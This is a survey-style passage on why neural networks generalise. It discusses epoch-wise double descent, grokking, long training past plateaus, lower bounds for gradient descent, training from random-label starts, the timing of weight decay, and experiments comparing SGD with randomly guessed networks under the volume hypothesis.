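Some networks recover after overfitting. In epoch-wise double descent, the test error falls, rises and then falls again during a single run. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) studied this in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, using fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the training images mislabelled. They trained their largest network, which had six hidden layers, for 100,000 epochs. Up to epoch 100 it learned only the correctly labelled images, much as Chatterjee's MNIST networks did. Then it began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. After that the test loss fell again, although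 the network still fitted the wrong labels.

The two smaller networks showed no second fall in a million epochs. The test loss never rose for the network with four hidden layers, and it rose and stayed high for the one with two. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* proposes that the large network learned to handle correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. In its later layers, the average activity for correctly labelled images of a class grew steadily less similar to the average for wrongly labelled images of the same class. This might allow a network to memorise wrong labels without spoiling its other predictions, which would resemble Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's finding. But the network with four hidden layers separated the images about as well, so separation alone cannot explain the second fall.

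Label noise and network size both affect whether test error falls a second time late in training. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) varied the noise from 0% to 10% on CIFAR-10. Below 2.5%, no network showed this pattern. At 10%, the widest networks showed it strongly and the narrow ones hardly at all. With 20% noise, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found a second fall only in networks wide enough to fit the whole training set. Narrower ones did not recover within 4,000 epochs.

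Even after the recovery, the final gap is no smaller than the gap at the first low point. The test images in these experiments have correct labels, so they come from a different source than the training set. If 30% of the test labels were wrong too, a network that fitted every training label would have a gap in error rate of at least about 30 points, for the same reason as with Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's randomly labelled automobiles. At epoch 100, Kubo and colleagues' network had not yet fitted the wrong labels, so its gap would have been much smaller. Stopping near the peak at epoch 7,000, however, would give a larger gap than the final one.

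### Grokking

In grokking, a network first fits its training set perfectly while performing badly on new examples, and much later its test accuracy suddenly jumps. Researchers first reported it in 2022 in small transformers that learned arithmetic with remainders. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied division modulo a prime number *p*. With *p* = 7, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained transformers on half of all possible questions, which is 4,656 questions for *p* = 97, and tested them on the rest.

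They treat grokking as a race between two processes and measure the speed of each. The generalisation time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen questions. The memorisation time is the number it needs to fit random labels containing the same amount of information as the training answers. Three outcomes are possible:

- Very small networks learn neither the training answers nor the rule.
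- Somewhat larger ones learn the rule at once, even when they have enough capacity to memorise the answers, because for them generalising is faster.
- Above a certain size, memorisation is faster and the networks grok.

Larger networks memorised the training set much faster. Memorisation took about 12 × e^(11.1*f*) epochs, where *f* is the share of a network's measured capacity that the training set would fill. This is 37 epochs at *f* = 0.1 and about 3,100 at *f* = 0.5. Generalisation also became faster with size, but less steeply, so the curves of the two times against size cross. Across ten primes, the size at which they cross had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, but was about 48% larger.

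The race also explains the effect of more data. A larger prime gives more questions, which take longer to memorise. The fitted formulas predicted that beyond *p* ≈ 168, no network of any size would consistently grok. None did at 193, 197 and 199, but a few did at 173, 181 and 191, so the threshold is approximate. Song and Ye point out that their generalisation time may include some memorisation, because a network can do both at once.

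Weight decay is the usual explanation for why a general rule eventually replaces a memorised table. According to several studies that Song and Ye review, the rule needs smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. However, they also cite work in which networks grokked without explicit regularisation. In their own experiments, the crossing point still corresponded to the start of grokking when they varied weight decay, the step size and the share of questions used for training, although the size of the error changed.

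For these networks, stopping between memorisation and the late jump in test accuracy leaves a very large accuracy gap, while training to the end almost closes it. A patience criterion would stop training before the improvement. Grokking also supports explanations based on the final solution, because the rule that generalises becomes dominant only late in training. But the arithmetic task is unusual in that every question has exactly one right answer.

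### Training through a plateau

Even standard image classifiers can improve after they seem to have stopped improving. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) tried to explain why networks trained with large batches do worse on new images. They call this loss of accuracy the "generalization gap", which here does not mean the difference between test and training loss.

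Hoffer and colleagues trained a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 and reached a validation accuracy of 92.83% with batches of 128 and 86.10% with batches of 4,096. A larger step size and a change to how the network normalises its activations raised the large-batch figure to 90.50%. They then trained the large-batch network for as many steps as the small-batch one, or 32 times as many epochs, and its accuracy rose to 93.07%. Geiping and colleagues later found that too few steps also hurt full-batch training.

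Hoffer and colleagues also kept training at the initial high step size after the validation error had levelled off, while the training error was still falling. When they later cut the step size, the validation error dropped sharply, and the final network was better than one whose step size they had cut at the start of the plateau. Training can therefore be making progress even while the validation error is flat. This result need not conflict with the advice of Hardt, Recht and Singer to train fast, because their bound limits the difference between test and training loss, whereas Hoffer and colleagues measured accuracy.

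### What theory says about long training

An upper bound on the test loss that grows with training time does not prove that long training does harm, because the bound may be loose. In *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023) study when long training does harm for gradient descent and SGD on smooth convex losses. As in Lei and colleagues' bound, τ is the step size times the number of steps.

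If no single model minimises the loss on every possible example, as with noisy labels, then for some problems the excess test loss is at least of order

$$\frac1\tau+\frac{\tau}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of training examples. This matches the known upper bound, so overfitting is unavoidable in the worst case. With 10,000 examples and constants ignored, the excess is 0.02 at τ = 100 and about 1 at τ = 10,000.

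If one model minimises the loss on every example, the excess is much smaller. Up to τ of order *n*, it is of order 1/τ + 1/*n* + τ/*n*², with matching upper and lower bounds. For 10,000 examples and τ = 10,000, that is 0.0003. For longer training, the upper bound keeps growing and reaches 1 at τ = 100 million, but the lower bound stays near 1/*n*, or 0.0001. Zhang, Teng and Zhang conjecture that the upper bound is too pessimistic and that longer training need not hurt in this case. They support it with proofs for problems with a single weight and for high-dimensional linear regression, but the general case remains open.

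Long training helps on modular division, where one model can be right about every example. No model can do this for text, because most passages could continue in several ways, and models trained repeatedly on the same text eventually overfit. In epoch-wise double descent, networks recover despite noisy labels, so the lower bound for noisy data is a worst case. Adversarial training is harder to classify. Its labels are mostly correct, but networks overfit badly under the standard objective, and nobody knows whether networks of this size could be robust on every image.

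## Experiments that keep the training data and change the path

Most of the evidence so far compares one network at different times in its training. A more direct test of path explanations is to train several networks to fit the same training set perfectly by different routes, then compare them on new examples. If none of them makes training errors, any difference in test accuracy is also a difference in the generalisation gap, measured in accuracy.

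### A start from random labels

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) made copies of every training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy and gave it a random label. They trained a network on these copies with plain SGD until it had memorised the labels, then trained it on the original images with the true labels. A control network started from ordinary random weights. These are the test accuracies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Every network reached at least 99.99% training accuracy.

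| Training on the true labels | Ordinary start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| With weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| With momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| With data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| With all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

With plain SGD, the bad start lowered test accuracy by 29 points, and by as much as 40 points on other data sets. This may be because the weights moved less from the bad start. SGD moved them by only about 0.2 times their final length, compared with about 0.9 times from an ordinary start. It seems to have changed the memorising network just enough to fit the true labels.

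In linear regression, learning random labels first need not do lasting harm. If a model starts from zero weights and trains on random labels for the same inputs, its weights stay in the span of those inputs, so further training on the true labels still ends at the least-norm solution. In Chatterjee and Zielinski's toy data, learning the labels 1, −1, 1 and −1 gives the private features weights equal to those labels and the common feature a weight of 0. Training on the true labels then takes the private weights to 0.2 and the common weight to 0.8, the same values as when training starts from zero. In a deep network the loss is not convex, and the path can determine which fitting solution training reaches.

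The experiment shows that fitting the data, or reaching a minimum of the training loss by SGD, does not guarantee good generalisation. The momentum row is especially informative because momentum changes only the path, not the loss or its minima. However, the networks that generalised badly also had larger norms, and small changes to an image more easily made them misclassify it, which suggests smaller margins. The results are therefore compatible with an end-point explanation, in which the path led to a bad solution that can be identified by its norm and margin.

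The bad start is also unusual because the weights already depend on the training images before the real training begins. Chatterjee's stability argument assumes initial weights that are independent of the training data, so it does not apply here. Liu and colleagues note that an unusual step-size schedule might let plain SGD escape the bad start, but they deliberately used only standard schedules.

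### When regularisation acts

A gentler way to change the path is to change when a standard regulariser acts. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained two image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mostly for 200 epochs. They turned weight decay or data augmentation off partway through training, turned it on only partway through, or applied it for a window of 50 epochs.

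On CIFAR-10, using weight decay throughout training gave a test error of about 5%. Switching it off after 100 epochs made no measurable difference, but waiting until epoch 50 to start it raised the error to about 7%. Using weight decay only for the first 50 epochs raised test accuracy by 1.92 points compared with no weight decay. Using it only from epoch 25 to 75 raised accuracy by 1.39 points, and using it only from epoch 50 to 100 raised it by just 0.24.

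These results are hard to explain by the stationary points of the loss. Weight decay moves those points by adding a penalty on large weights. A network that receives weight decay only early in training generalises as well as one that receives it throughout, even though it finishes training on the loss without the penalty. Starting weight decay at epoch 50 leads to worse generalisation, although the network finishes on the same penalised loss as one that receives it throughout. The norm of the weights kept changing after each switch, so the weights were not stuck.

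The usual measures of the final solution did not match the accuracy results either. Weight decay in the first 50 epochs gave a larger final norm but better accuracy than weight decay from epoch 25 to 75. Golatkar and colleagues also measured curvature by the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the Hessian. Across networks with 100% training accuracy, test accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with the highest curvature during training. Its correlation with the final curvature was 0.29, which was not statistically significant.

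Part of the timing effect may come from the step size, which fell by 3% per epoch. It was 22% of its starting value by epoch 50 and 5% by epoch 100. Each step of weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to the step size, so weight decay that started late was also weaker. A schedule that cut the step size every 60 epochs gave similar results. Runs with a constant step size could have separated the strength of weight decay from its timing, but they were inconclusive because their test error was almost twice as high.

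The effect of timing also depends on the regulariser. At least in the main experiments, a 50-epoch window of data augmentation helped about equally at any point in training, so the claim that only early regularisation matters holds much better for weight decay.

### Guessing the weights

The opposite experiment removes the training path altogether. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew all the weights of a network at random, again and again, until the network classified every training example correctly. They report that networks found this way, by a method they call guess and check, were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained with SGD.

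The experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with over 10,000 weights. According to the slides for a talk on this work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the training sets held 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The same network could fit its training images and misclassify 10,000 test images, so very bad solutions existed, but random guesses tended not to find them. Guessing is impractical for larger training sets because a random yes-or-no function fits even 32 labels only about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

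For more examples and classes, Chiang and colleagues used searches without gradients, such as changing one weight at a time, and generalisation was again similar to SGD's. These searches still follow a path, though, and according to the slides they do not directly support the idea behind guessing. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* had reported that 13 different training methods, two of them without gradients, all gave networks that generalised far better than a linear model.

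Chiang and colleagues explain their results by the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume than those that do not. If so, almost any method that fits the data will find a solution that generalises well, without needing a particular path or a special end point.

### Why most fitting networks might generalise

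A short counting argument gives this position its force. Suppose that a random guess computes the right function with probability *p*, and that there is no label noise. A network that misclassifies a share ε of new examples fits *n* random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^*n*, which is at most e^(−ε*n*). On average over training sets, the share of fitting guesses with an error rate above ε is therefore at most

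$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon n}}{p}$$

Suppose a randomly guessed network fits all 50,000 training examples with probability *p* = e^(−1000). Nobody could find a fitting network by guessing at those odds, but at most a fraction e^(−500) of the fitting networks have an error rate above 3%. The argument works even for a huge network, provided that *p* is not too small.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that *p* can be large enough in ReLU networks when a small network explains the data. Consider a network with *W* units in each of *D* layers, and a smaller one with *w* units in each of *d* layers. The large network computes the small one's function if the weights into *w* chosen units per layer have suitable values, along with the output weights. That fixes about *wWD* weights, and only approximately. Most of the network's roughly *W*²*D* weights are free, so a vast number of settings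 compute nearly the same function. For a random fitting network with bounded weights, they bound the probability of a wrong prediction by about

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. With *w* = *d* = 5, *W* = 1,000 and *D* = 10, the bound becomes useful above about 250,000 examples, although the network has about ten million weights. The small network only has to exist, and the guesser does not need to know it.

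A further theorem shows that random networks that fit the training data can generalise even when some of the labels are wrong. But its bound is of order *Wq*, where *W* is the width and *q* is the share of wrong labels. At a width of 1,000 with 1% wrong labels, *Wq* is 10, which is useless as a bound on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. A theorem in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) gives a number of examples that is sufficient for deep linear networks to generalise, and networks with two, four and six layers found by guessing behaved as it predicts.

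The counting argument can also cover early stopping. Let *p* now be the probability that a guess reaches some given level of training error, not necessarily zero. By a standard inequality, the gap in error rate among such guesses is rarely much larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/p)}{2n}}$$

For an untrained network, *p* is 1 and the formula gives zero. With 50,000 examples, it gives 0.01 at *p* = e^(−10) and 0.1 at *p* = e^(−1000). The formula offers the single explanation of untrained, early-stopped and converged networks that Chatterjee and Zielinski demand, but only for guessed networks. Applying it to SGD requires assuming that SGD reaches fairly typical networks among those with the same training error.

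### Does SGD find typical solutions?

Chiang and colleagues compared SGD with guessing only among networks that had similar training loss after their weights were normalised. According to their slides, SGD would perform much better without this restriction, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this agreement between SGD and guessing to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, which produce large outputs. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny, so SGD almost stops, leaving the class boundary close to the data. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNet networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%,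 against 82.8% for guessing. With smaller, standard starting weights, it reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guessing did not change, because rescaling a ReLU network's layers does not alter its decisions.

Peleg and Hein then started SGD from randomly guessed networks that already fitted the data. Further training improved nearly all of them, and they ended about as accurate as networks trained from standard random weights. In this small problem, good solutions therefore make up little of the volume of weights that fit the data, and SGD itself is biased towards them.

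Varying the width and depth of the networks further separated the effect of SGD from that of the architecture. Wider networks generalised better with SGD but hardly better with guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks did worse with guessing and the same or worse with SGD, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. These experiments used yes-or-no tasks with at most a few dozen images, and Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

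*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guessing fails in a simpler model, where wide networks reconstruct a hidden matrix from a few measurements by multiplying weight matrices together. As the network gets wider, the product of random weight matrices approaches a matrix of independent random numbers. Fitting the measured part then gives no information about the rest, so guessing does no better than ignoring the data. For two layers without a nonlinear function, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small weights succeeds at any width.

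Increasing depth has the opposite effect to increasing width. A product of many random matrices is close to a rank-one matrix, so if the hidden matrix also has rank one, guessing approaches perfect generalisation as the network gets deeper. Whether most solutions that fit the training data generalise well therefore depends on how well the architecture suits the problem. The result for wide networks is consistent with Madhow and Wang, whose bound also gets worse as the width grows.

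*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) extended the comparison to 600 images and all ten classes. It used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that the number of possible networks is finite. The method flips a few weights at a time, instead of guessing, and steers towards rarely visited levels of accuracy to estimate how many networks have each test accuracy. The longest run took about 27 days. For the paper's base network, which has about 76,000 weights, the table gives the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training set and the average test accuracy for gradient descent.

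| Training images | MNIST, typical fit (%) | MNIST, gradient descent (%) | FashionMNIST, typical fit (%) | FashionMNIST, gradient descent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Gradient descent's lead shrank from 30 to 13.5 points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on FashionMNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. However, on MNIST, a deeper network's lead grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images.

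The results are more mixed when measured by error rates than by points of accuracy. With 30 MNIST images, the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On FashionMNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. These results cannot show whether gradient descent's lead would disappear with 50,000 images or with ordinary weights.

Some studies find no advantage for trained networks over typical low-loss ones. Pakman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yang, Zhang and others that used simulation methods from physics on larger data sets. In many of its models, typical low-loss networks did as well as carefully trained ones or better, though in one example their advantage vanished in wide enough networks. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) also reports that, in a small network, typical solutions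 that fit the training data had much higher test accuracy than trained ones.

### Matching the end points

None of these experiments changes only the path, because networks that take different paths also end with different weights. An experiment can still test whether the path matters if the final solutions match on the properties used by explanations based on the final solution.

1. Choose one architecture and one training set, and train several hundred networks by each of several routes, such as ordinary SGD, a start from random labels, early weight decay and late weight decay.
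2. Record each network when its training loss, normalised for the scale of the weights, reaches a fixed value.
3. Measure its norm and flatness in ways that rescaling the layers does not affect.
4. Compare the test losses of networks from different routes that agree on all three measures.
5. Repeat this at several values of the training loss, so that the comparison includes networks stopped early.

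If solutions reached by different paths generalise equally well once their loss, norm and flatness are matched, the path matters only because it selects their norm and flatness. If they generalise differently, loss, norm and flatness are not enough to explain generalisation. Some other property of the final weights could still account for the difference, so the experiment can rule out particular explanations based on the final weights, but not all of them.

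Peleg and Hein came closest to such a comparison. After one epoch, their SGD networks had normalised losses similar to those of guessed networks, but were more accurate on new images within the same range of loss. Their comparison matches the end points on loss but not on norm or flatness.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) shows that matching on flatness also needs care. Fan and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and estimated the size of the low-loss region around each solution, using the loss on a small fraction of the data. All the solutions fitted that fraction. The network trained on it alone sat in the largest region, but those trained on more data generalised far better. Adding mislabelled images instead gave solutions in smaller regions that generalised badly. A small region can therefore surround a network that generalises very well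 or very badly. However, the extra images gave the better networks more information, so the experiment did not change the path alone.

The choice of measure can also decide the result. When Chiang and colleagues normalised the weights, guessed networks of equal loss improved as they got wider. Peleg and Hein instead used a normalisation based on how fast the output changes with the input, and found that wider networks did worse. Researchers would need to choose their measures before looking at the test results.

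Different training paths may also lead to solutions whose properties do not overlap. Fully trained SGD networks and guessed networks differed so much in normalised loss that Peleg and Hein considered it essentially impossible to compare them at equal loss. One remedy is to end training with a phase that pushes every network towards the same norm and flatness. This phase would also be part of the path, but all the networks would share it, so any remaining difference would have to come from the earlier steps.
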